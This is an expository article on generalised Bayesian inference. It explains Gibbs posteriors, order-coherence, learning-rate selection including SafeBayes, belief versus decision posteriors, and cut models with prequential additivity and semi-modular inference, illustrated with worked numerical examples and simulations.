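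4. The left sides of the first two equations must therefore add up to the left side of the third. Write x = p_1/p_0 and y = p_2/p_1, so that p_2/p_0 = xy. Now let p_0 shrink towards zero while x and y stay fixed. The weight on θ_2 approaches 1 at every stage, so the second term in each equation approaches g′(1). What remains is g′(xy) = g′(x) + g′(y) − g′(1).
5. The function g′(x) − g′(1) therefore turns products into sums. The only continuous functions that do this are multiples of the logarithm, so g′(x) = k ln x + g′(1). Integrating gives g(x) = k x ln x + (g′(1) − k)(x − 1).

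The last term has no effect, because the average of ν/π under π is always 1. The penalty is therefore k KL(ν‖π), and k must be positive for the minimum to be unique. This proof assumes that g is differentiable, but Bissiri and Walker had already proved the theorem without that assumption.

The constant k is 1/η. Order-coherence thus determines the form of the update but not the learning rate. Nicholls and colleagues later extended the theorem to certain losses that depend on current beliefs.

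### What goes wrong with other penalties

Each value starts with weight 1/2. The loss for θ_1 is 1 higher than the loss for θ_2 on the first observation and 1 lower on the second. The total losses are therefore equal, and a single update on both observations leaves the weight on θ_1 at 0.5. The table shows the results of updating in stages, with η = 1 for KL and no extra factor on the other penalties.

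| Penalty | After +1 | After +1, then −1 | After −1, then +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(ν‖π) | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chi-squared | 0.375 | 0.492 | 0.508 |
| KL(π‖ν), the reversed divergence | 0.293 | 0.541 | 0.459 |

For the chi-squared penalty, Bissiri and Walker give a formula that multiplies each value's weight by 1 plus half the difference between the average loss and that value's own loss. With two values, this changes the weight p by dp(1 − p)/2, where d is the difference between their losses. The first observation lowers the weight by 0.125, from 0.5 to 0.375. The second raises it by only 0.117, because p(1 − p) is smaller at 0.375 than at 0.5. Repeating the same two observations takes the weight to 0.483, although both values have the same total loss over all four.

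The KL penalty avoids this because it changes the log odds by exactly −ηd, whatever the starting odds, so equal and opposite losses cancel.

### An argument from odds

The published paper also derives the update without using a penalty. Bissiri and colleagues assume that the update depends only on the prior and the loss, and that it is order-coherent for losses that add. They also assume that a higher loss lowers a value's weight, and that adding the same constant to every value's loss changes nothing. Their last important assumption is that an analyst who learns that θ lies in some smaller set should get the same distribution whether they discard the other values before the update or after it.

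Consider three values. The odds of θ_1 against θ_3 equal the odds of θ_1 against θ_2 times the odds of θ_2 against θ_3, and this must remain true after an update. The discarding rule allows the analyst to update the odds for any two values while ignoring the third. Now suppose θ_2 and θ_3 have the same loss, so the odds between them stay at s. Let f(d, t) be the new odds when the old odds are t and the loss difference is d. Then

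f(d, ts) = f(d, t) s.

Setting t = 1 shows that the new odds are the old odds times a factor that depends only on d. By order-coherence, the factor for d_1 + d_2 is the product of the factors for d_1 and d_2. The factor must also fall as the loss rises, so it must be exp(−wd) for some positive w. This update gives the Gibbs posterior with learning rate w.

Order-coherence would not be enough without the discarding rule. One update for a finite list of values adds each value's loss to the reciprocal of its weight, then adds the same constant to every reciprocal so that the weights sum to 1. This update is order-coherent because losses accumulate in the reciprocals. In the example with losses of +1 and −1, it moves the weight from 0.5 to 0.382 and then back to exactly 0.5. It also minimises expected loss plus a penalty, the Itakura–Saito divergence, which is not a g-divergence.

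The reciprocal update breaks the discarding rule. Suppose three values start with equal weights and have losses of 1, 0 and 0. The first value ends with weight 0.382 if the analyst discards the third value before updating, and 0.423 if the analyst discards it afterwards. The Gibbs posterior with η = 1 gives 0.269 in either order. The theorem about penalties excludes the reciprocal update because it covers only g-divergences, so the discarding rule is the more informative reason for preferring the Gibbs posterior.

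### Losses that do not add up over observations

Both arguments assume that the losses on separate blocks of data add up to the loss on all the data. Many useful losses compare observations with each other, and splitting the data omits the comparisons between observations in different blocks.

One such loss comes from the Cox model, a standard method for studying survival times, which Bissiri and colleagues apply to 918 colon cancer patients and 15,608 genetic markers. At each death, the model assigns every patient still under observation a probability of being the one to die. This probability is proportional to exp(βx), where x is the patient's marker value and β is the unknown effect of the marker. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the patient who died.

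Suppose there are only two patients, one with marker value 1 who dies first and one with marker value 0. The first death has a loss of 0.693 if β = 0 and 0.313 if β = 1. With equal prior weights on these two values and η = 1, the weight on β = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.594. This update comes entirely from comparing the two patients. If the analyst processes them one at a time, each patient is the only one who could have died, so the loss is zero for every β and the weight stays at 0.5.

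Clustering has the same problem. Bissiri and colleagues group 16 southern US states by their Republican vote in the 18 presidential elections from 1900 to 1968. The unknown is the grouping, and the loss is the sum of squared distances from each group's average. If a group contains votes of 20% and 40%, its average is 30% and the loss is 100 + 100 = 200. If the two votes are processed separately, each is its own average and the loss is zero. A loss defined on pairs of observations likewise omits every pair split between blocks. Four observations make six pairs, but two blocks of two contain only two of those pairs.

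An analyst can still form a Gibbs posterior from the whole batch. Two hospitals could also send their data at different times, provided the analyst defines the total loss as the sum of the two hospitals' losses. That sum leaves out comparisons between patients at different hospitals, so it differs from the loss for the pooled patients.

A changing learning rate also breaks order-coherence, even if the loss is additive. Let η = 1/√n, where n is the number of observations in the update, and suppose each of four observations adds 1 to the loss difference between two parameter values.

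| How the analyst processes four observations | Loss difference times η | Final odds from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 7.4 to 1 |
| Two blocks of two | 4 × 0.707 = 2.83 | 16.9 to 1 |
| One at a time | 4 × 1 = 4 | 54.6 to 1 |

The analyst can avoid the discrepancy by keeping the original prior and all the losses, and recomputing the distribution from them whenever new data arrive. The current distribution is then no longer a sufficient summary of the past. Some risk bounds use learning rates that depend on the sample size in this way.

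### Choosing the learning rate

The learning rate η has to match the scale of the loss, so an analyst who changes the unit of measurement must change η too. With η = 1, the temperature example would give odds of about 37 to 1 in Fahrenheit, instead of 7.4 to 1 in Celsius.

Bissiri and colleagues suggest several methods for setting the rate η, without recommending one for every purpose. In the simplest, the analyst imagines one set of data and states how much it should change the odds between two parameter values. If a single reading of 13 degrees should double the odds of 14 against 16, then exp(2η) = 2, and η is 0.347. An analyst who thinks of the prior as worth a certain number of observations can also use that number to set the rate.

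A third method balances the data against the prior before any data arrive. The analyst computes the expected loss from one observation and the expected value of ln(π_max/π(θ)), where π_max is the highest density of the prior, and chooses η so that η times the first equals the second. With a normal prior centred on zero and squared loss, the second quantity is 1/2. If the observations have variance σ² around θ, the expected loss is σ², so η = 1/(2σ²), and the Gibbs posterior equals the ordinary posterior for normal data. However, the calculation needs a joint distribution for θ and the data, which generalised Bayes was supposed to spare the analyst from specifying. Bissiri and colleagues therefore propose estimating the expected loss from the data, by fitting θ to all the observations but one and computing the loss on the one left out. The rate then depends on the data, so updating in stages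 and re-estimating the rate each time will generally not give the same posterior as updating on all the data at once.

The same is true if the analyst chooses η so that the posterior agrees with confidence intervals. For the voting data, Bissiri and colleagues set the rate by deciding how much a grouping must reduce the loss to convincingly beat a random one. They describe the result as quite stable, but two settings that differ only in the strictness of this standard give rates of 0.0036 and 0.0012. Tripling the rate cubes the factor by which the data change the odds, so if the lower rate multiplies the odds of one grouping over another by 10, the higher rate multiplies them by 1,000.

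### SafeBayes

Peter Grünwald's SafeBayes method chooses the learning rate based on how well each rate would have worked so far. It is meant for cases where no parameter value in the model is correct, in which ordinary Bayesian updating can fail to settle on the best available value. Rodemann, Augustin and de Heide (2023), in *Interpreting Generalized Bayesian Inference By Generalized Bayesian Inference*, explain that under a fairly mild condition a suitable rate, often below 1, makes the posterior concentrate near the distribution in the model that is closest to the truth in KL divergence.

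The suitable rate depends on the unknown truth, so SafeBayes estimates it. For each candidate η, the version in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) computes

Σ_i E[−ln p_θ(x_i)],

where the average in each term is over the Gibbs posterior with rate η after the first i − 1 observations. In a regression, the probabilities also depend on the explanatory variables. The method tries a grid of rates and chooses the one with the lowest sum.

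*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) introduces this criterion through Dawid's interpretation of the Bayes factor as a comparison of prequential log scores. SafeBayes treats each learning rate as a competing forecaster. The forecaster draws one value of θ at random from its current distribution and forecasts with that p_θ alone, rather than with the average of the forecasts, and the sum is its expected prequential score. It uses a random draw because an average of several forecasts can predict better than any of them alone, so a good score for the average does not show that the posterior has concentrated on a good θ. The criterion penalises a posterior that spreads its weight over values with poor individual forecasts.

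*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) restricts the learning rate η to the range from 0 to 1. In its examples, the randomised version of SafeBayes works better than the other version that Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen proposed.

The rain model with possible chances of 0.2 and 0.8 is small enough to check by hand. The even prior gives an expected log loss of 0.916 on the first day, whatever η is. Over four days, the sums are:

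| Learning rate | Rain, rain, rain, dry | Dry, rain, rain, rain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (keep the prior) | 3.67 | 3.67 |
| 1/2 | 3.56 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 3.31 | 3.67 |

In the first order, SafeBayes chooses η = 1. In the second order, every rate gives the same sum, because the extra loss from learning faster after a misleading first day exactly equals the loss it saves later. The best rate can also change suddenly. It is 1 after two rainy days but becomes 0 if the third day is dry, which means going back to the prior.

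These swings show why SafeBayes is not order-coherent. It selects η using a sum whose terms depend on current beliefs, so the order of the days can affect the choice of η and, through it, the final posterior. Four days of data are too few for choosing a learning rate in practice, and the swings matter less in long series.

### When the result is an ordinary posterior

Bissiri and colleagues insist that their update is a valid statement of belief about θ_0 and not an approximation to one. McAlinn and Takanashi accept the formula but dispute this interpretation. They call a distribution a belief posterior if it comes from Bayes' theorem and a joint probability model for the data and θ. They prove that a Gibbs posterior is of this kind, for all possible data, if and only if

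l(θ; x) = −(1/η) ln p_θ(x) + c(x),

where p_θ is a likelihood and c(x) does not depend on θ. The proof compares the two formulas for the posterior. They can agree for every θ only if p_θ(x) equals exp(−ηl(θ; x)) times a factor that depends on x alone.

Not every loss has such a likelihood, because probabilities must add up to 1 for every θ. McAlinn and Takanashi give the example of measurements y_i that vary around zero with unknown standard deviation σ, with total loss

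L(σ) = Σ y_i²/(2σ²).

This loss is the negative log-likelihood of the normal distribution without the term n ln σ. Omitting that term can reverse the conclusion about σ. Suppose σ is either 1 or 2 and there are ten measurements, each equal to 1 or −1. The loss is 5 for σ = 1 and 1.25 for σ = 2, so with an even prior and η = 1 the Gibbs posterior odds are about 43 to 1 in favour of σ = 2. With the full normal likelihood, the odds are about 24 to 1 in favour of σ = 1.

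No likelihood corresponds to this loss. For every y except zero, exp(−ηy²/(2σ²)) increases with σ, and multiplying it by a factor that depends only on y does not change that. A corresponding likelihood would therefore have to give every non-zero measurement a higher probability as σ increased, while the total stayed at 1, which is impossible.

The median's loss passes the test. If x can be any real number, the integral of exp(−η|θ − x|) over x is 2/η for every θ, so multiplying the exponential by η/2 gives the likelihood for a Laplace distribution. The main example of updating without a model is therefore formally identical to ordinary Bayesian updating with a Laplace model. The theorem establishes only whether some probability model would give the same posterior, and an analyst who chose the distance loss to avoid modelling temperatures may not believe that temperatures follow a Laplace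 distribution.

A learning rate below 1 raises a similar issue when the loss is already a log score. Rodemann and colleagues rewrite the update as ordinary Bayes with the prior π(θ) p_θ(x)^(η−1). In the rain model with η = 1/2, one rainy day moves the even prior to 1/3 on the dry hypothesis and 2/3 on the wet one. Bayes' theorem gives the same result from a prior of 2/3 on dry and 1/3 on wet. But the analyst could have chosen that prior only after seeing the rain, because a dry day would have required the opposite one. Rodemann and colleagues call this interpretation counterfactual.

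### Decision posteriors

If no likelihood fits the loss, McAlinn and Takanashi call the result a decision posterior, a rule for choosing θ at random after seeing the data. In that case π is a default rule that need not express beliefs. They point out that someone who cares only about expected loss would not randomise. In the temperature example, putting weight p on 14 degrees and 1 − p on 16 degrees gives an expected loss of 7p + 9(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 1. The Gibbs posterior keeps some weight on 16 degrees only because the objective it minimises also penalises moving away from π.

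McAlinn and Takanashi justify the KL penalty for decisions by adding a requirement they call separability. Suppose an analyst has two unrelated problems, such as estimating the median temperature and the median wind speed. If the default rule treats the two as independent and their losses add, separability requires the best joint rule to treat them as independent too. The penalty for the joint problem must therefore be the sum of the penalties for the two problems.

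The KL divergence has this property because the logarithm of a product is a sum. The chi-squared divergence lacks it because separate penalties D_1 and D_2 give a joint penalty of D_1 + D_2 + D_1D_2, and the last term makes each problem's contribution depend on the other.

KL(ν‖π) and the reversed divergence KL(π‖ν) both add in this way, for the same reason, so McAlinn and Takanashi are not quite right to conclude that KL(ν‖π) is the only g-divergence, up to scale, that does. Their result still holds because they also require order-coherence, which the reversed divergence does not satisfy, as the earlier table shows. But order-coherence alone already restricts the g-divergences to KL, so separability is a further motivation for KL and does not narrow the choice. They acknowledge that separability is unreasonable when problems interact, as in rankings, networks and dependent time series.

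The distinction affects how analysts may compare models. As McAlinn and Takanashi showed in their objection to Fong and Holmes, adding a function of the data alone to a loss changes Z but not the posterior. They find this ambiguity in ordinary practice. Empirical likelihood, which assigns a weight to each observation instead of assuming a distribution, has two common conventions whose losses differ by n ln n. With 100 observations and η = 1, switching between them changes Z by a factor of 100^100 but does not change the posterior.

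Subtracting each model's lowest loss would remove the ambiguity, but also the difference in fit that the comparison is meant to measure. If the best parameter value has a total loss of 100 in one model and 10 in another, both losses become 0. Z then depends only on the prior and on how the losses of the other values compare with the lowest.

### Belief or decision?

Bissiri and colleagues defend the belief interpretation by supposing that the analyst knows the true distribution of the data. They say that ν_1 would then represent beliefs about θ_0 better than ν_2 if ν_1 had the lower expected loss. Since the true distribution is unknown, they replace the expected loss with the loss on the data plus the KL penalty.

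The expected loss is a weighted average of the losses of individual parameter values, so the best possible ν puts all its weight on θ_0. Judging ν by its expected loss rewards certainty in the right answer, but it gives an uncertain person no reason to report their uncertainty accurately. Scoring a rain forecast by its absolute distance from the outcome has the same fault. All the uncertainty in the Gibbs posterior comes from the penalty, and coherence does not determine the penalty's size.

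Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, hold that people who use generalised Bayes must, like any other Bayesian, be prepared to offer bets at their posterior odds, and that the loss therefore needs careful scaling. In the temperature example, an analyst must be willing to bet at 7.4 to 1 that the median is 14 degrees if η = 1, but only at 1.2 to 1 if η = 0.1. Updating is order-coherent at both learning rates, so the coherence theorem does not determine which bets the analyst should accept. Interpreting the posterior as belief therefore requires a separate argument for the learning rate.

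Bissiri and colleagues reply, fairly, that ordinary Bayesians seldom believe their models either. When every parameter value in a model is wrong, a Bayesian posterior at best expresses beliefs about which value is closest to the truth, and a loss defines what counts as closest. On McAlinn and Takanashi's definition, such a posterior still counts as belief because a likelihood exists, even if the analyst knows that the likelihood is false. An analyst who has checked that a Gibbs posterior's 95% intervals contain the true median about 95% of the time may have better grounds for betting on it than on a Bayesian posterior built from a false likelihood.

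## The cut model and the definition of prequential additivity

Studies of cervical cancer can combine surveys of how many women in a population carry the human papillomavirus (HPV) with medical records of how many develop cancer. With both kinds of data for several populations, an epidemiologist can estimate the infection rates from the surveys and then estimate how strongly cancer depends on infection. The second step needs a further assumption, for example that the logarithm of the cancer rate rises linearly with the infection rate.

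An ordinary Bayesian analysis estimates everything at once, so it will change its estimates of the infection rates if that makes the cancer counts fit the line better. This is sensible if the line is right, but otherwise a bad model of cancer spoils good estimates of infection. A cut model prevents this by basing beliefs about infection rates on the surveys alone.

Pharmacologists often do something similar because, as Pompe and Jacob (2021) explain in *Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap*, they understand how the body processes a drug better than how the drug affects the body. They fit a model of the first process on its own and feed its estimates into a model of the second.

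Nicholls and colleagues asked whether a cut model is a coherent belief update in the sense of Bissiri and colleagues. The theorem about Gibbs posteriors assumes an additive loss, but the cut model's loss is not additive, so they introduced prequential additivity to cover it.

### Cutting the feedback

Let Z be the trusted data and Y the doubtful data. The distribution of Z depends on a parameter φ, and the distribution of Y depends on both φ and another parameter θ. In the cancer study, φ stands for the infection rates and θ for the intercept and slope of the line. Bayes' theorem gives

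π(φ, θ | Y, Z) = π(φ | Y, Z) π(θ | Y, φ), with π(φ | Y, Z) ∝ π(φ) p(Z | φ) p(Y | φ).

The factor p(Y | φ) is the average of p(Y | φ, θ) over the prior beliefs about θ given φ. It is the only route by which Y affects beliefs about φ. Kock, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals*, call it the feedback term. A cut model deletes it, which leaves

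cut posterior = π(φ | Z) π(θ | Y, φ).

The doubtful data still determine what to believe about θ for each value of φ, and uncertainty about φ carries over to θ.

In practice, analysts draw many values of φ from π(φ | Z) and run a separate simulation of θ for each one, which is slow. The cut function in OpenBUGS, a widely used statistics program, takes a shortcut. As Pompe and Jacob recount, Martyn Plummer showed in 2015 that this shortcut does not converge to the cut posterior.

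### A loss that depends on current beliefs

A Gibbs posterior with learning rate 1 is proportional to the prior times exp(−loss). The cut posterior is proportional to the prior times p(Z | φ) p(Y | φ, θ)/p(Y | φ), so the loss that produces it must be

l(φ, θ) = −ln p(Z | φ) − ln p(Y | φ, θ) + ln p(Y | φ).

The first two terms are the ordinary log loss. The third removes the credit that φ would otherwise get for making Y probable.

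The third term has a prequential interpretation. By the chain rule for marginal likelihoods, −ln p(Y | φ) is the total log loss of a forecaster who takes φ as given and learns θ as the Y data arrive. The part of the cut loss that involves Y is therefore a difference D, the log loss of a fixed θ minus that of this forecaster. For every φ, the average of exp(−D) over the prior for θ is 1, so the Y data can change the distribution of θ but not the marginal distribution of φ.

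To compute p(Y | φ), the analyst has to average over beliefs about θ, so the loss of a fixed pair (φ, θ) depends on what the analyst believed when the data arrived. Nicholls and colleagues remark that earlier researchers do not seem to have considered such losses explicitly.

### The definition

Suppose the data arrive in K blocks, each containing some of Y, some of Z, or both. Write π_0 for the prior and q_k for the beliefs that a given update produces from the first k blocks, with q_0 = π_0. Nicholls and colleagues, in their Definition 2, call a loss prequentially additive with respect to that update if

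l(φ, θ; all data, π_0) = Σ_k l(φ, θ; block k, q_{k−1})

for every division of the data into blocks, with the data taken in any order. The definition has to name an update because the update determines the beliefs q_{k−1} on the right-hand side. If a loss is additive and ignores beliefs, it satisfies the condition automatically.

The cut loss satisfies prequential additivity with respect to the cut posterior. It is enough to prove this for two blocks, because either block can be split further. The observations are independent given φ and θ, so the two ordinary log-loss terms add up over blocks, and we only need to check the terms in ln p(Y | φ).

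1. Let Y_1 and Y_2 be the parts of Y in the two blocks. For the first, the term is ln p(Y_1 | φ), where p(Y_1 | φ) is an average over the prior π_0(θ | φ).
2. After the first block, the cut model's beliefs about θ given φ are π(θ | Y_1, φ) = p(Y_1 | φ, θ) π_0(θ | φ)/p(Y_1 | φ).
3. For the second block, the analyst averages p(Y_2 | φ, θ) over these new beliefs. The result is the prior average of p(Y_1 | φ, θ) p(Y_2 | φ, θ), divided by p(Y_1 | φ). That is p(Y | φ)/p(Y_1 | φ).
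4. Adding the logarithms cancels p(Y_1 | φ) and leaves ln p(Y | φ), the term for all the data at once.

This is the chain rule again, applied separately for each value of φ. The key second step works because the cut changes beliefs about φ but keeps the beliefs about θ given φ exactly as Bayes' theorem gives them.

### Two observations

Let φ be 1 or 2 with equal prior weights, and let θ be low or high, also with equal weights. Each observation of Y is 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 is:

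| | θ low | θ high |
|---|---|---|
| φ = 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| φ = 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

There are no Z data, so under the cut the weight on φ = 1 must stay at 0.5 whatever Y is. If both observations are 1, p(Y | φ) is 0.34 for φ = 1 (the average of 0.04 and 0.64) and 0.26 for φ = 2 (the average of 0.16 and 0.36).

Now take the observations one at a time. The first has probability 0.5 under either value of φ. It changes the weights on low and high θ to 0.2 and 0.8 if φ = 1, and to 0.4 and 0.6 if φ = 2. The probability of a second 1 is therefore 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 if φ = 1, and 0.52 if φ = 2. The products 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34 and 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.26 agree with the direct calculation. The cut losses are:

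| Parameter values | First observation | Second, with updated beliefs | Both at once | Sum if the analyst reuses the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 1, θ low | 0.916 | 1.224 | 2.140 | 1.833 |
| φ = 1, θ high | −0.470 | −0.163 | −0.633 | −0.940 |
| φ = 2, θ low | 0.223 | 0.262 | 0.486 | 0.446 |
| φ = 2, θ high | −0.182 | −0.143 | −0.325 | −0.365 |

In every row the second and third columns add up to the fourth, apart from rounding. The last column shows why the loss is not additive in the ordinary sense. An analyst who computes the second loss from the original prior uses 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in place of both 0.34 and 0.26. Dividing by the same number for both values of φ removes none of the feedback, so the weight on φ = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.34/(0.34 + 0.26), or about 0.567. This is exactly the full Bayes weight, so the calculation undoes the cut.

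### What the name does and does not mean

Nicholls and colleagues took the word "prequential" from Dawid and Musio's prequential score, whose terms also depend on what the model has learnt so far. But Dawid and Musio's score is a sum by definition, whereas the cut loss has its own formula for the whole data set, so it has to be proved that the block losses add up to it. The cut loss also scores fixed values of φ and θ rather than a model's forecasts.

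The prequential principle does not imply prequential additivity. The principle limits what a judge may use in assessing forecasts and does not cover losses on parameter values or the revision of beliefs. SafeBayes, for example, adds up one-step-ahead losses, in the spirit of Dawid's work, but is not order-coherent.

### Theorem 2.1

Carmona and Nicholls had already proved in *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) that cut models are order-coherent. Theorem 2.1 of Nicholls and colleagues gives a general condition for order-coherence. If a loss is prequentially additive with respect to its own Gibbs posterior, then that posterior is order-coherent and is the "optimal, valid" update for the loss. "Valid" here means that the update minimises expected loss plus a divergence from the prior.

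Order-coherence takes one line. After the first block, the beliefs q_1 are proportional to π_0 exp(−l(block 1; π_0)). Updating them on the second block gives a distribution proportional to

π_0 exp(−l(block 1; π_0) − l(block 2; q_1)),

and by prequential additivity the exponent is minus the loss for all the data.

The rest of the proof follows the argument of Bissiri and colleagues that the divergence must be KL. They used additivity once, to make the loss differences d_1 and d_2 for the two blocks add up to the difference for all the data. Nicholls and colleagues treat the beliefs q_1 as part of the information that arrives with the second block, so d_2 depends on both the new data and q_1. Prequential additivity then gives the same sum, and the rest of the algebra is unchanged.

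This half of the theorem adds less than the first because ordinary additive losses, a special case of prequentially additive ones, already exclude every g-divergence except KL if a single penalty has to work for all losses. The proof also tests rival penalties in an odd way. It calculates the second block's loss from the Gibbs beliefs q_1, although an analyst using a rival penalty would hold different beliefs by then.

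### Is the argument circular?

Nicholls and colleagues admit that a loss that depends on the prior gives the discussion "a circular feeling". They derived the cut loss from the cut posterior, and by the theorem the cut posterior is then the right update for that loss. The definition of prequential additivity also requires an update to be specified before asking which update is right. They answer that the theorem settles the question, because the update that minimises expected loss plus KL is the one they started with.

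A deeper worry is that every order-coherent update that gives all parameter values positive weight has a prequentially additive loss, so all such updates are valid under Theorem 2.1. For any such update, we can define the loss of a parameter value as minus the logarithm of the ratio of its new weight to its old weight. The Gibbs posterior for this loss is the update itself. The losses over successive blocks are −ln(q_1/q_0), −ln(q_2/q_1) and so on, and they add up to −ln(q_K/q_0). Because the update is order-coherent, this sum is the loss for all the data at once.

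One of them is the reciprocal update from the previous section, which moved a weight from 0.5 to 0.382 and back to 0.5. Its belief-dependent losses are ln(0.5/0.382) = 0.269 and then −0.269, which sum to zero, as they should for two observations that cancel out. The discarding rule of Bissiri and colleagues excludes this update, but it is a valid Gibbs posterior once losses may depend on beliefs.

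Prequential additivity with respect to the Gibbs posterior is thus order-coherence expressed in logarithms. Theorem 2.1 is a convenient way to check that a proposed update is consistent over time, and the cut model passes this check. The reason for using a cut model must instead come from evidence that the model for Y is wrong.

### Partial cuts

Cutting all the feedback can waste information. If Z is a small sample and the model for Y is only slightly wrong, the doubtful data could make φ much more certain at the price of a small bias. Semi-modular inference, which Carmona and Nicholls introduced in 2020, lets some of the feedback through. Nicholls and colleagues study three versions, each of which runs from the cut model at one extreme to full Bayes at the other:

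- γ-SMI raises the feedback term to a power, so that φ receives p(Y | φ)^γ. The cut is γ = 0 and full Bayes is γ = 1.
- η-SMI raises the likelihood to a power before averaging over θ, so that φ receives the average of p(Y | φ, θ)^η. This η plays the part of a learning rate for the doubtful data alone.
- δ-SMI blurs the doubtful data, as if each observation of Y were known only to within an error of size δ. Full Bayes is δ = 0, and the cut is the limit as δ grows.

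All three versions inherit prequential additivity because the analyst blurs or discounts Y only when learning about φ. Given φ, the full Y data determine beliefs about θ in the usual way, so these beliefs match those in the cut model after every block. The terms in ln p(Y | φ) therefore still telescope, and γ-SMI only multiplies them by the constant 1 − γ. The extra terms in the other two versions are sums over single observations, so they are also additive.

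The example with two observations shows that the versions can behave quite differently. The weight on φ = 1 is:

| Power | γ-SMI | η-SMI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cut) | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1/4 | 0.517 | 0.488 |
| 1/2 | 0.533 | 0.500 |
| 3/4 | 0.550 | 0.529 |
| 1 (full Bayes) | 0.567 | 0.567 |

The weight rises steadily with γ-SMI but first falls with η-SMI, so a small amount of feedback under η-SMI moves φ in the opposite direction from full Bayes. This happens because a low power shrinks the advantage φ = 1 has from its 0.64 under high θ but leaves the penalty for its 0.04 under low θ.

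η-SMI uses a second copy of θ only to pass information to φ. Order-coherence holds for φ, θ and the copy together, so the analyst must also carry beliefs about the copy from one block to the next. With η = 1/2, resetting these beliefs to the prior after the first observation gives a final weight of 0.476 instead of 0.5.

Nicholls and colleagues liked γ-SMI's simplicity but wrote that they did not know how to compute it in practice, since p(Y | φ) is usually an intractable integral. Frazier and Nott made a version of it practical in *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference* (2022) by using normal approximations for large samples. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Lee, Liu and Nicholls, 2025) shows that the risk functions behind γ-SMI and η-SMI converge as the samples grow, so the contrast in the table applies mostly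 to small samples.

### Biased data

A partial cut needs a value for γ, η or δ, and coherence does not determine it. Nicholls and colleagues choose the value whose forecasts of new data have the best expected log score. They try this on three examples, the first of which comes from a 2009 paper on modular models.

The trusted data are 25 measurements of φ with standard deviation σ_z. The doubtful data are 50 measurements of φ + θ with standard deviation 1, where θ is an unknown bias. The true values are φ = 0 and θ = 1. The prior for φ is flat. The prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.33, so the analyst is far too optimistic about the bias. The three versions of semi-modular inference coincide in this example. The best score came at δ = 3.5, which corresponds to η = 0.08.

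The preprint gives σ_z as 2 in the text and 3 in the appendix, and both cases are easy to work out from the paper's formulas. The error in the table is the expected squared distance between a posterior draw of φ and the true value, averaged over repeated data sets.

| | Average estimate of φ (σ_z = 2) | Posterior standard deviation (σ_z = 2) | Error (σ_z = 2) | Error (σ_z = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
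| Full Bayes | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| δ = 3.5 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Cut | 0 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The discrepancy matters because the cut beats full Bayes if σ_z is 2 but loses to it if σ_z is 3. At 3, the trusted data are too noisy to suffice alone. The partial cut beats both at either value, which agrees with what Nicholls and colleagues report for their single simulated data set. They tried six random seeds to get one in which the cut and Bayes posteriors were easy to tell apart on a graph. They also found that the expected log score hardly changes with δ, so the best δ is hard to locate.

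The case for a full cut is stronger when the prior is worse. Pompe and Jacob ran a similar simulation in which the prior for the bias had a standard deviation of only 0.1 and the trusted sample was a tenth the size of the doubtful one. Across 50 simulated data sets, the cut model predicted new trusted data better than the full model did.

### A curved line and the HPV data

In the second example, the model for Y has the wrong functional form. The 50 trusted measurements are normal with mean φ and standard deviation 3. The 50 doubtful ones have standard deviation 0.25, and under the model their mean is φ + θX, where X is a known number between 0 and 2. Their true mean is φ + θX^k, with φ = 0 and θ = 1. Nicholls and colleagues vary k from 1, where the model is right, to 2, where the true mean is quadratic in X but the model's is linear.

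At k = 2, the full Bayes posterior for φ is concentrated around the wrong value, with a mean near −0.65 and a standard deviation of about 0.07. The cut posterior is centred on the right value but has a standard deviation of 0.42. Over 100 simulated data sets for each k, full Bayes had the smaller squared error when k was close to 1, and the cut did when k was close to 2. The partial cut, with δ chosen by leave-one-out cross-validation on the trusted data, performed about as well as the better of the two in each case. For values of k in between, it did slightly better than both in squared error and clearly better in expected log score. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing sensibly between full Bayes and the cut without knowing k.

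The third example is the HPV study, with 13 populations. The number of infected women in each survey has a binomial distribution, and the number of cancer cases has a Poisson distribution whose rate depends on infection through the straight line. Full Bayes and the cut give clearly different answers for the intercept and slope. Full Bayes has the best estimated score for predicting cancer counts, because fitting the surveys and counts together compensates for some of the line's faults. The cut is best for predicting infections, because the survey model is sound and adding the cancer counts only makes its predictions worse.

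The same data show that the size of a partial cut can be hard to judge from η. By the score for cancer counts, η = 0.1 is about equivalent to δ = 8, which means treating each count as known to within 8 cases. This is a mild adjustment, since the median count is 162, even though η = 0.1 looks close to a full cut. Nicholls and colleagues therefore prefer δ, which has the same units as the data.

### Does coherence matter for a wrong model?

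Order-coherence is easy to defend when the model is right, because the order in which independent observations arrive then carries no information. But people use cut models when they think part of their model is wrong. Nicholls and colleagues call order-coherence axiomatic when they define it, but in their discussion they accept that critics may reject it for a misspecified model. They still find it desirable if the fitted model treats the observations as independent given the parameters. This preference is reasonable and has a practical benefit, since two laboratories that process the same data in different batches will agree, though both may still be wrong.

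Coverage is a more serious problem. A 95% interval has correct coverage if it contains the true value in 95% of repeated data sets. Pompe and Jacob prove that intervals from cut posteriors can have incorrect coverage in large samples, for two reasons. Like ordinary Bayesian posteriors, cut posteriors misstate uncertainty when the model is wrong. They also ignore correlation between the errors in the two data sets, which may arise when both come from the same people. This second problem is peculiar to cut models and can occur even if the models for Y and Z are each correct.

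Suppose each of n people supplies one measurement with mean φ and another with mean φ + θ, both with variance 1, and the priors are flat. The cut posterior for θ has variance 2/n, but if a person's two errors have correlation r, the actual sampling variance of the estimate of θ is (2 − 2r)/n. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true θ 99.4% of the time when r = 0.5 but only 89% of the time when r = −0.5, and collecting more data does not correct this.

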